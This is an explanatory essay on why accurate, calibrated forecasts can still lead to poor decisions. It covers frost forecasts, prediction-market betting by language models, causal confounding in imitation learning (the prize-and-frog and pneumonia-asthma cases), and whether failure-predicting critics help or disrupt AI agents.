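Raeth and Ludwig gave more prominence to another measure, the gap between the cost a user expects and the cost the user incurs. On the frost task, ArchesWeatherGen's gap was up to 19% smaller or 15% larger, depending on the plants. Decision calibration compares the averages of these two costs, but Raeth and Ludwig measured the size of the gap for each forecast and then averaged the sizes, which can favour overconfident forecasts. On a safer night in the orchard, a correct 5% forecast implies an expected cost of 0.50. The actual cost is 0 or 10, so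 the gap averages 0.95. A 0% forecast leads to the same decision, but its gap averages only 0.50. The costs users incurred are therefore better evidence, and they also show the reversal.

### What a small excess log loss guarantees

A small excess log loss does limit how much a user can lose. Let P be the true probabilities, Q the forecast, and R the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. Let a be the best action under P and b the best action under Q. The user takes b and loses the expected payoff of a minus that of b, both calculated under P.

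Total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Replacing P with Q changes the expected payoff of any action by at most R × TV. Under Q, action b is at least as good as action a. So a can be better under P only because of the change in a's expected payoff and the change in b's, which together come to at most 2R × TV. Pinsker's inequality states that TV is at most √(KL(P, Q)/2). Therefore

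loss ≤ R √(2 KL(P, Q)).

The bound also holds for averages over many decisions, because the average of the square roots of several numbers is never more than the square root of their average.

This is reassuring when little is at stake. If the excess log loss is 0.0014 nats and payoffs differ by at most €1, the user loses at most about 5 cents per decision.

A forecaster who announces 0.01% when the true probability is 0.1% also has an excess log loss of 0.0014 nats. Suppose the event is a machine failure that costs €1 million, and a €500 inspection would prevent the damage. The true expected damage is €1,000, so the inspection is worthwhile. The forecast implies expected damage of only €100, so the user skips the inspection and loses an average of €500 per decision compared with inspecting. The bound would allow a loss of about €53,000. If every amount were a thousand times larger, the average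 loss would be €500,000, but the log loss would be the same.

Testing may not expose the error either. If an event has a true probability of 0.1% in each of 1,000 cases, there is a 37% chance that it never happens, and the 0.01% forecast would then have the better log loss.

The bound is also loose in the orchard, where R is 10. It limits the loss from relying on A to 1.70 a night, but the actual loss is 0.25. For B, the limit is 2.95 and the actual loss is zero. The worst possible policy, protecting the trees only on the safer nights, loses 2.25 a night more than the best one, so B's bound doesn't rule out any policy.

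### Scores built for a task

An evaluator who knows the user's costs can score a forecast by the cost of the best response to it. That cost is 1.00 for A and 0.75 for B. This score is proper, but it isn't strictly proper because every forecast above 10% leads to the same action and gets the same score.

Medical researchers often use a version of this score called net benefit. For a threshold c and n patients, it is

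net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × c/(1 − c).

A true positive is a patient who needs treatment and gets it, and a false positive is one who gets it unnecessarily. The threshold determines how much a false positive counts against a true positive. Someone who would act on a 10% risk accepts up to nine false positives for each true positive, so each false positive counts as 1/9 of a true positive. If we count each night in the orchard as a patient, A's net benefit is 0.194 and B's is 0.222. One unit of net benefit is the benefit of protecting the trees on a frosty night, which is 9 in the table's units, so the difference of 0.028 corresponds to the table's 0.25.

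A decision curve plots a forecast's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. A forecast adds nothing at thresholds where it doesn't beat both. At a threshold of 10%, A has the same net benefit as protecting the trees every night. At 60%, B's net benefit is −0.125, which is worse than the 0 from never protecting them.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, identify two limits of this approach. Its proponents avoid measuring the area under the curve, so they cannot say which model is better overall when two curves cross. Net benefit also assumes that the disease will be as common among future patients as in the test data, but developers often train and test medical models on samples with an unusually high share of sick patients. The researchers propose a log score that averages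 performance over a plausible range of disease rates and accounts for the relative harm of different errors. This score assumes that sick patients look the same whether the disease is common or rare, and that healthy patients do too.

Weighted scores are another compromise. A weighted CRPS counts errors more heavily at the temperatures that matter most, such as those near freezing, and remains proper. The weights are hard to choose if the user's costs result from a complicated planning problem. Shahroudi and Kull's team trained a neural network to learn them by matching the score to the results of the user's decisions. They also proved that transformations that keep the score proper can't always produce a perfect match.

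### Betting returns

In a prediction market, forecasters bet money on their forecasts. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens might sell for 50 cents, and a forecaster who thinks the event is more than 50% likely can buy it.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give an example of how a more accurate forecast can lose money. An event has a true probability of 60%, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens is priced at 50 cents. A cautious forecaster says 45% and a bold one says 90%. The cautious forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33, but bets against the event and loses 10 cents per contract on average. The bold forecaster is further from the true probability but bets on the event, and gains 10 cents per contract on average.

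The benchmark Prophet Arena tested 23 language models on 1,367 events from the exchange Kalshi. Each model staked $1 on every market, on whichever side its forecast favoured. All of them lost money on average. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best Brier score but only the sixth-best return, 94 cents per dollar. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best return, 98 cents, but ranked ninth on the Brier score. GPT-4o came second on returns and fifteenth on the Brier score. Over all 23 models, the rank correlation between Brier score and return was only about 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

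Chance probably accounts for much of this disagreement. The margin of error on Claude Opus 4.1's return was 9 cents either way, a range that includes the returns of half the other models. A few long shots can dominate the results. The University of Chicago's *Breaking new ground in machine learning and AI* describes a bet on Toronto Football Club, which o3-mini gave a 30% chance of winning when the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid nine times the stake.

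Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out exactly how accuracy and profit are related. Suppose a forecaster with probability p faces a price q and buys 2(p − q) contracts, or bets against the event if that number is negative. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the profit is

2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)².

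The term in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the market in Brier score. The last term is the squared disagreement between them, which can't be negative. In a real market, the bettor also loses some money because large orders move the price. If that loss is small, a forecaster who beats the market's Brier score can expect a profit. A forecaster with a worse score than the market can profit too, if the disagreement is large enough. The bold forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.08 worse than the market's, but the squared disagreement is 0.16, which leaves an expected profit of 0.08.

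The researchers simulated bets on 94,453 archived forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt, assuming that the bets did not move prices. The five combinations that beat the market's Brier score returned 26% to 39%. GPT-5.5 with one prompt was less accurate than the market but still made 17%. The rank correlation between the advantage in Brier score and the return was about 0.8. The formula accounts for some of that correlation, but the correlation is still about 0.7 with equal stakes on every market.

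Returns depended heavily on the betting rule. With Claude Fable 5's forecasts, betting in proportion to the disagreement returned 29%, betting equally on every market returned about 2%, and betting only on the largest disagreement within each question lost about 19%.

In a smaller test, AI agents chose their own bets on the 2026 football World Cup. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four agents to forecast all 104 matches and stake up to $100 of virtual money on each. The Brier scores below add up the errors for a win, a draw and a loss.

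| Agent | Brier score | Log loss | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | −18.1% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 0.814 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | +3.7% |

Claude had the best Brier score by a small margin and the worst return. Grok came first on both log loss and returns. The four agents made very similar forecasts, favouring the same result in 92% of matches, but their bets differed. Claude bet against the bookmakers' favourite 58% of the time, and Grok did so 5% of the time. Favourites did well in this tournament, and staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned 10%. The returns therefore reflect the agents' betting policies, and one good month for favourites, more than their forecasts.

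### When the users are unknown

A forecaster with many unknown users still has good reason to prefer a general score. Shahroudi and colleagues, who favour task-specific evaluation, acknowledge that weather forecasters can't foresee every use of their work. A forecast built for one task can also fail when the task changes slightly.

Suppose a forecaster trained only to minimise the first grower's costs forecasts 1% on the safer nights and 11% on the riskier ones. These forecasts are on the correct sides of the 10% threshold, so the grower pays an average of 0.75 a night, the lowest possible. If the price of protection then doubles, the threshold rises to 20%, which is above both forecasts. The grower stops protecting the orchard and loses an average of 2.75 a night, whereas using the true probabilities would have kept the cost to 1.25. The problem would have been visible beforehand in the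 log loss, because these forecasts have an excess of 0.26 nats, about 18 times A's.

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, offer a method for a provider who must choose one predictor for everybody. Their informativeness gap is the most that any user could gain by relying on one predictor instead of another. To put users on the same scale, they consider only decisions in which the payoff of each action varies by at most 1 between outcomes. The gap depends on which predictor is being replaced, so the provider calculates it both ways. In the orchard, A's largest advantage over B is 0.20 per decision, and B's largest advantage over A is 0.07. A provider who wants to limit the most any user could lose from the choice would pick A, as would one who relied on log loss.

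The grower with the 10% threshold would still be better off with B, and could find this out from a record of past forecasts and frosts by adding up what following each forecaster would have cost. This works because covering the trees doesn't change whether frost comes, so the grower can use the same record to calculate the cost of any policy, including those never tried.

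## Why can a model predict actions and outcomes well yet misjudge its own actions?

Records like the grower's are harder to use when the action might change the outcome. Suppose a village in a drought keeps a diary of its rain dances for 100 days. Dancing doesn't affect the rain, but the elders are more likely to dance when the sky looks like rain.

| Sky | Danced | Did not dance |
|---|---|---|
| Promising | 15 days, 12 wet | 5 days, 4 wet |
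| Unpromising | 20 days, 1 wet | 60 days, 3 wet |

It rained on 13 of the 35 days with a dance (37%) and on 7 of the 65 days without one (11%). These percentages are P(rain | dance) and P(rain | no dance), the chances of rain for someone who sees whether the village dances. But it rained 80% of the time under a promising sky and 5% of the time under an unpromising one, with or without a dance. It would rain on 20% of days whether an official ordered a dance every day or banned dancing, so P(rain | do(dance)) and P(rain | do(no dance)) are both 20%.

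The sky is a confounder, a cause of both the action and the outcome. If u is the confounder, a the action and y the outcome, then

P(y | a) = Σᵤ P(u | a) P(y | a, u)

P(y | do(a)) = Σᵤ P(u) P(y | a, u).

The formulas differ only in the weight they give each kind of sky. Seeing a dance raises the probability of a promising sky from 20% to 43%, while ordering a dance leaves it at 20%. The second formula, called back-door adjustment, gives the effect of an action from records if the records include every confounder and each action sometimes occurs at each value of the confounders.

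Log loss rewards the first kind of probability. A forecaster who knows only whether the village danced, and gives a 37% chance of rain if it did and 11% if it didn't, is calibrated and has a log loss of 0.45, against 0.50 for the base-rate forecaster. These forecasts help someone in the next valley who hears the drums decide whether to take an umbrella, but they would mislead the villagers about whether to dance.

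### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed what happens when a system trained on such records starts to act. A prize is placed in one of two boxes with equal probability, and a frog in the other. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew.

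The model gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, which is the best prediction anyone could make about the expert without knowing where the prize is. Once the expert opens box 1, the model gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in that box, and the prize is always there.

Now the model chooses a box. It has no reason to favour either, so it picks at random, say box 1. In the records, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was in it, so the model again gives the prize a probability of 1, but half the time it finds the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own guess as evidence about where the prize is.

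The model's outcome forecasts have zero log loss on the expert's choices and infinite log loss on the model's own choices. If the expert sometimes errs, the losses are finite, but the problem remains.

| How often the expert finds the prize | Model's forecast of a prize | Log loss, expert's choices | Log loss, model's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 2.31 |
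| 100% | 100% | 0 | infinite |

For the model's own choices, the correct forecast is always 50%, which has a log loss of 0.69. As the expert gets better, the model scores better on the records but worse on its own choices. The model is perfectly calibrated on the expert's choices in every row, and more records of the same kind would not help because it already has the exact probabilities.

### Treating one's own actions as interventions

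The remedy is to update on the results of one's own actions but not on the fact of having chosen them. Let θ be the hidden arrangement, a the action and o what the model then observes. Ordinary conditioning gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a),

while treating the action as an intervention gives

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The second formula drops P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take action a under arrangement θ. This factor is informative when the expert chooses the action, because the expert knows θ, but not when the model chooses without knowing θ. In the box problem, the corrected model keeps the probability of a prize at 50% until it opens the box.

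Ortega and colleagues also tried a longer problem with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model's first play wins nothing. If the model conditions on its own choice, the choice counts 6 to 1 in favour of that machine over any other, and the loss counts 3 to 1 against. The probability that the machine is the best rises from 20% to 33%. If the model treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%.

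In two of three simulated runs of 20 plays each, the conditioning model settled on the wrong machine, and in one of those it played that machine 19 times. The intervening model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs alone prove little, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

The corrected procedure is Thompson sampling, a standard method for problems of this kind. The system draws one possible arrangement at random according to its current probabilities, does what the expert would do if that arrangement were the true one, and updates its probabilities based on the result. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, point out that this policy can converge on the expert's behaviour without being the fastest way to reach it, because it does not choose actions for the information they would provide.

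A model that has learned only to predict the next item in a sequence can't simply switch to the second formula, because that requires knowing which hidden causes lie behind the records. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model take its own actions during training while an expert who knows θ shows what it should have done at each step. They then compute the model's log loss on the expert's answers. The expert must be available during training, so a fixed archive of demonstrations isn't enough.

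Language models have a version of this problem because their own output becomes part of the text from which they predict the next word. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it was, so a model trained on their writing may continue as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

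### When conditioning is harmless

If the model's input includes everything the expert based the choice on, the choice adds no information and the two formulas agree. A label on each box would be enough. The formulas also agree if the recorded actions were random.

Conditioning on its own actions does a model little harm if observations soon reveal the hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who hear a forecast of ice and slow down. A self-driving car that learns from them without access to the forecast could take its own high speed as evidence that the road is clear. If the wheels slipped at once, the slipping would soon outweigh that false evidence. But if the ice lay only on a distant bend and the human drivers slowed down for the whole journey, the car could grow more confident that the road was clear with every mile before the bend.

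Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, sets out the formal conditions under which P(outcome | history, action) equals P(outcome | history, do(action)). Among cases with the same history, the choice of action must be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Every action of interest must also sometimes occur. (A third condition, consistency, is that the recorded outcome is the one the same action would have produced if someone had imposed it.)

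Skilled experts tend to violate the second condition because they rarely make bad moves. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how this affects world models, which predict how an agent's surroundings will change. If the expert nearly always takes the same action in a given situation, a model can fit the data while ignoring the action. It then predicts what usually followed in the expert's runs, regardless of which action a planner is evaluating. Evaluators could detect this by trying different actions from the same situation, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such tests largely absent from recent work in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*

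An agent's records of its own behaviour can mislead it too. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that enters a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5 and running away gives 0. The agent has learned to hug teddies and run from grizzlies. To save computation, its planning model leaves out the bears and uses only actions and rewards. The model predicts a reward of nearly 1 for entering the forest and hugging, because the recorded hugs were mostly of teddies. But an agent that hugged whichever bear it met would average only 0.25.

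The error matters if the agent can instead stay at home and earn 0.6. A planner using the model would go to the forest, where even the best policy, which looks at the bear before deciding, earns only 0.5. Giving the planning model the information that the agent's policy acted on, here the kind of bear, fixes the error.

### Pneumonia and asthma

Predictions can also mislead people who are deciding on an action that the model doesn't include. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

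A third method, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there brought their death rate below the average. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their death rate low.

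The asthma rule was therefore right about P(death | asthma) under the hospitals' existing policy, but the admission decision depended on P(death | asthma, do(treat as outpatient)). Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Removing the rule would, if anything, have increased the log loss.

The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they had no way to see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have had low death rates because they received aggressive treatment. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find and change the weight it gave asthma.

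Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate model that graphs each patient characteristic's contribution to the predicted risk. They used data on 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. The researchers suggest deleting the asthma graph or having an expert redraw it. Either change relies on medical knowledge that isn't in the data. Deleting the graph gives patients with asthma the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which may still be far below their risk if they were sent home.

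In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) notes that the original model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally receive. Forecasts that are suitable for setting premiums can be dangerous for deciding whom to admit, even though their scores are the same.

### One predictor, two opposite treatments

The doctors in the asthma case could at least tell that something was wrong, because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, give an example where the predictions and outcomes contain no clue. Let x summarise a patient's condition, let A be the dose of a drug relative to the standard dose, and let the outcome be

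Y = x + E·A + noise,

where higher outcomes are better and E is the effect of one extra unit of the drug.

In the first world, past patients received 1 unit more than the standard dose on average, and each extra unit raises the outcome by 1. In the second, past patients received 1 unit less on average, and each extra unit lowers the outcome by 1. The average outcome for a patient with condition x is x + 1 in both worlds, and outcomes vary around that average by the same amount. A model that predicts x + 1 is therefore perfectly calibrated in both, and any forecast based on x alone has the same log loss in both. Neither measure can show whether an extra unit of the drug helps patients, as it does in the first world, or harms them, as it does in the second.

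Nyberg and colleagues show how the accurate prediction can make a doctor's decision worse. Suppose the first world is the real one, and the doctor correctly expects the drug to help but wrongly believes that past patients received less than the standard dose. A patient with x = 1 arrives, and the model predicts an outcome of 2. The doctor infers that low doses must have raised past outcomes, concludes that the drug is harmful, and gives the standard dose, so the patient's expected outcome is 1. Without the prediction, the doctor would have given the extra unit, and the expected outcome would have been 2.

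If the developers had disclosed the average past dose, the same prediction would have led the doctor to the right choice. The average is enough here because the doctor knows the rest of the equation and past doses did not depend on the patient's condition. In the pneumonia data, however, patients who seemed sicker got more care. A doctor who knew this could infer that the risk at home is higher than predicted, but not how much higher.

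Recording the actions as well may still not show how a new player's actions would turn out. In a second box game, a host secretly places the prize in whichever box the player chooses. The records would look exactly like the expert's in the first game, with each box opened half the time and a prize every time. If a player who knows nothing about the boxes is offered a sure payment worth three quarters of the prize, they should take it in the first game, where opening a box is worth only half a prize on average, but open a box in the second, where they would always win. Someone who has only the records cannot tell the games apart and must follow the same policy in both. Even tossing a coin between the two options loses an average of one eighth of a prize in either game, compared with the better option.

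Yu proves that, for a family of environments with two actions, every method of learning from records has positive regret in the worst case, even with unlimited records, while the result of a single informative intervention makes zero regret possible. The same ambiguity affects prediction markets that price the outcomes of possible actions. Methods for estimating effects from records avoid it only by adding assumptions about how people chose the recorded actions.

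### Can a model learn to experiment from records?

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system trained only on records can still learn what its actions do, because records can include other people's experiments. A reader of a scientific paper learns from the researchers' interventions without having made any. A model could likewise learn from records how to experiment, then run its own experiments once it can act.

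They tested this with a system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the results to raise a chosen variable as far as possible. The researchers trained an agent only to predict the expert's actions. D never affected E in the training data but was the strongest influence on E in the tests, so the agent had to discover this link through its own experiments. It still earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the best ones more often than they matched those that rules based on correlation would make.

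This is compatible with the prize-or-frog result. The expert in these records didn't know the links at the start and experimented on every variable, whatever the links were. Its later choices depended on results that the imitator could also see. An expert that already knew the links would have skipped the experiments, and a model trained on its records would have learned to skip them too.

The agents also needed to intervene during the test, because observing the variables was not enough. In harder tasks, explanations mattered too. Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, a game in which one undisclosed feature (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward. Four worked examples covered two of the three features. The model could work out that the third feature was the relevant one in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations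 or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that their causal systems were small and simple and allowed only a few kinds of experiment.

Another approach is to train a model further on the results of its own actions. Douglas and colleagues first trained a small model on games in which experts opened padlocks with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had random settings that only the experts knew. The model learned to predict that the lock would open once the last switches had moved, and it made the same prediction after its own guesses. Further training on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and true chances of an open lock from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still had no access to the random settings, so the share of locks it opened barely changed, from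 16.3% to 17.1%.

The hidden cause can also be the skill of whoever makes the next move. In another of their examples, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn gives a 50% chance of winning regardless of the later choices, and any other sequence loses. Among random players who win, two thirds began with a heart, because most players who begin with a diamond choose a heart later and lose. A model that imitates those winners therefore begins with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always choose two more diamonds after a first one. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises the share of games it begins with a diamond from one third to one half, then two thirds, then four fifths.

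A wrong guess in these games harms no one. In the pneumonia case, the equivalent experiment would mean sending some patients with asthma home and counting the deaths. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care just to get better data.

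## Does predicting failure tell you when to step in?

Whether stepping in is worthwhile depends on how much it would improve the outcome, which can differ greatly between cases with the same predicted risk of failure. Schools try to identify students who are likely to drop out, phone companies look for customers who are about to leave, and developers watch AI agents for signs that a task is going wrong. A common policy is to step in whenever the predicted risk is above a threshold. That risk is the chance of failure if nobody steps in, so it doesn't measure how much stepping in would help.

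### Equal risk, different benefit

Suppose an AI agent is working on two tasks and has an 80% chance of failing each one if it continues alone. For each task, its operator can let it continue, hand the task to a stronger model, or quit. Success scores 1, failure scores -1, and quitting scores 0. A handoff subtracts 0.05 from the score. On task A, the agent is searching the wrong room, and the stronger model would succeed 90% of the time. On task B, there is an 80% chance that the agent has already destroyed an object it needs, so the stronger model would do no better.

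| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure if the agent continues | 80% | 80% |
| Value of continuing | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Value of handing over | 0.75 | −0.65 |
| Value of quitting | 0 | 0 |
| Best action | Hand over | Quit |

An operator who knows only the risk has to treat the two kinds of task alike. If they are equally common, handing over every task earns an average of 0.05, and quitting every task earns 0. An operator who could tell them apart would earn an average of 0.375, so one who relies on the risk alone earns at least 0.325 less per task.

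Recalibration can't recover this loss. The 80% forecast is already correct for both tasks, and any rule that converts one risk score into another gives both tasks the same new score. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of cases and adds a more general point. If recalibration applies a strictly increasing function T, a score p is above a threshold t exactly when T(p) is above T(t). An operator who can choose the threshold therefore has the same threshold policies available before and after such a recalibration. Recalibration can still help an operator with a fixed threshold, like the grower who protected the orchard whenever the forecast exceeded 10%.

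Let h be everything the operator knows about the run so far, and let Q(h) be the expected value of an action taken at that point. The benefit of stepping in is

τ(h) = Q_help(h) − Q_continue(h),

which is 1.35 on task A and −0.05 on task B. If the only choice is whether to help, the operator needs to know just the sign of τ. If quitting is also possible, the operator needs both values, because helping may be better than continuing and still worse than quitting. The history h may contain the necessary information, such as a record of the agent smashing a vase, even though the risk score doesn't.

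### Customers and students

Companies often make special offers to the customers they think are most likely to leave. The marketing researcher Eva Ascarza questioned this practice in *Retention Futility* (2018). She compared choosing customers by their risk of leaving with choosing them by "lift", meaning how favourably they respond to an offer (American Marketing Association, *Ascarza's Retention Futility*, 2019).

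In Ascarza's two field experiments, a membership organisation in North America offered some members a gift for renewing, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East offered some customers extra credit for topping up. Comparing customers who got an offer with those who did not lets a company estimate which kinds of customer respond. Choosing customers by lift (how much the offer is estimated to reduce their chance of leaving) rather than by their risk of leaving cut the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*.

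Contacting customers can also drive them away. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher tested this in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (2016), in which a company encouraged some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of those customers left, compared with 6% of customers who got no recommendation. Even a perfect forecast of who would leave without a recommendation could not have shown that recommendations would make more customers leave.

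The evidence is less conclusive for students at risk of dropping out. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System that used more than 40 facts about each student, such as test scores and family income, to estimate the chance of graduating from high school on time. It then labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions with the outcomes of about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The predictions had an AUC of 0.80.

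The scores understated students' chances of graduating, but students with lower scores did graduate less often, so schools could still use the scores to rank students. However, the miscalibration distorted the ranking between groups. White students with an actual graduation rate of 80% had scores of around 35%, while other students with the same rate had scores closer to 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have helped the white students first. Recalibrating each group separately could have fixed this, because it can change the order of students from different groups.

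To estimate whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which here means comparing students just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. A student got that label if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 points, was below 78.5%. Students on either side of the cut-off should be nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in the graduation rate there measures the label's effect.

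Moving a student from the moderate-risk to the high-risk category raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Moving a student from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The warnings may therefore have done nothing or a lot of good. A 5-point effect would be about as large as the difference between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation.

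These estimates apply only to students near the cut-offs, and they measure the effect of a label rather than of any particular kind of help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools used them. Perdomo and colleagues also cite a trial that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to use an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades.

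Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have targeted help just as well using only information about schools and districts. Data on individual students improved the predictions only slightly, and five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Their argument depends on help working equally well for every student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If some students respond much better than others, neither method of ranking students by risk is designed to find them.

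### When stepping in makes an agent worse

An AI agent that seems to be failing may be about to succeed, and interrupting it can prevent that. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. Its AUC (usually called AUROC in papers on agents) was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a message telling it to reconsider, up to three times per task.

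The researchers ran each agent on the same tasks with and without the critic, which gives four possible results.

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | No change | Recovery |
| Succeeds alone | Disruption | No change |

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that turn into recoveries, and d the share of its successes that turn into disruptions. The critic changes the success rate by

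p r − (1 − p) d,

which is positive when p > d/(r + d). An agent that usually succeeds alone has few failures to recover and many successes to disrupt.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using a critic. They tried this with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and an agent that used the language model Qwen-3-8B. The agent alone failed 89% of the tasks, and the pilot gave r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The critic should therefore help if the failure rate is above 0.56/0.68, or 82%. At 89%, the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best version of the system raised success by 2.8 points.

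The pilot predicted the right direction, but a sample this small could easily give the wrong one. The estimated rates amount to about five recoveries and three disruptions per 50 tasks, so two fewer recoveries would have left no predicted gain.

The full tests also used the benchmarks HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and GAIA, whose tasks require web research and other tools. The researchers tried four versions of the system, pairing each response (undoing or warning) with each set of risk scores (original or recalibrated).

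| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success alone | Success with the critic, four versions | Best change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | −30.0 |
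| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% | +0.5 |

The critic improved results only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed without it. Vasudev and colleagues treat even the 2.8-point gain as a sign of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate of its size, because it is close to the smallest effect their test could detect. The losses for MiniMax are far too large to be due to chance.

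All the disruptions happened on tasks that the agent would have completed almost immediately. In one run, the agent immediately identified the star of *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. Then the critic stepped in and the agent started searching. The search triggered further warnings, and the agent ran out of steps without giving an answer. On HotpotQA, the share of tasks on which MiniMax gave no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

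Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA was 3 to 14 points lower with the critic than without it at all six thresholds tested between 40% and 90%. At the 60% threshold, recalibration made the system step in less often (from 2.5 times per task to 0.7 for GLM), but GLM still did no better on HotpotQA than it did alone.

A perfect failure predictor would never disrupt a success, so d would be zero. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that perfect prediction would raise success on HotpotQA by 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent. They conclude that accuracy is a secondary factor, which seems too strong. For MiniMax, perfect prediction would turn a loss of about 26 points into a gain of 4. The gain is small because the agent seldom recovers after an interruption, but avoiding the loss would be valuable.

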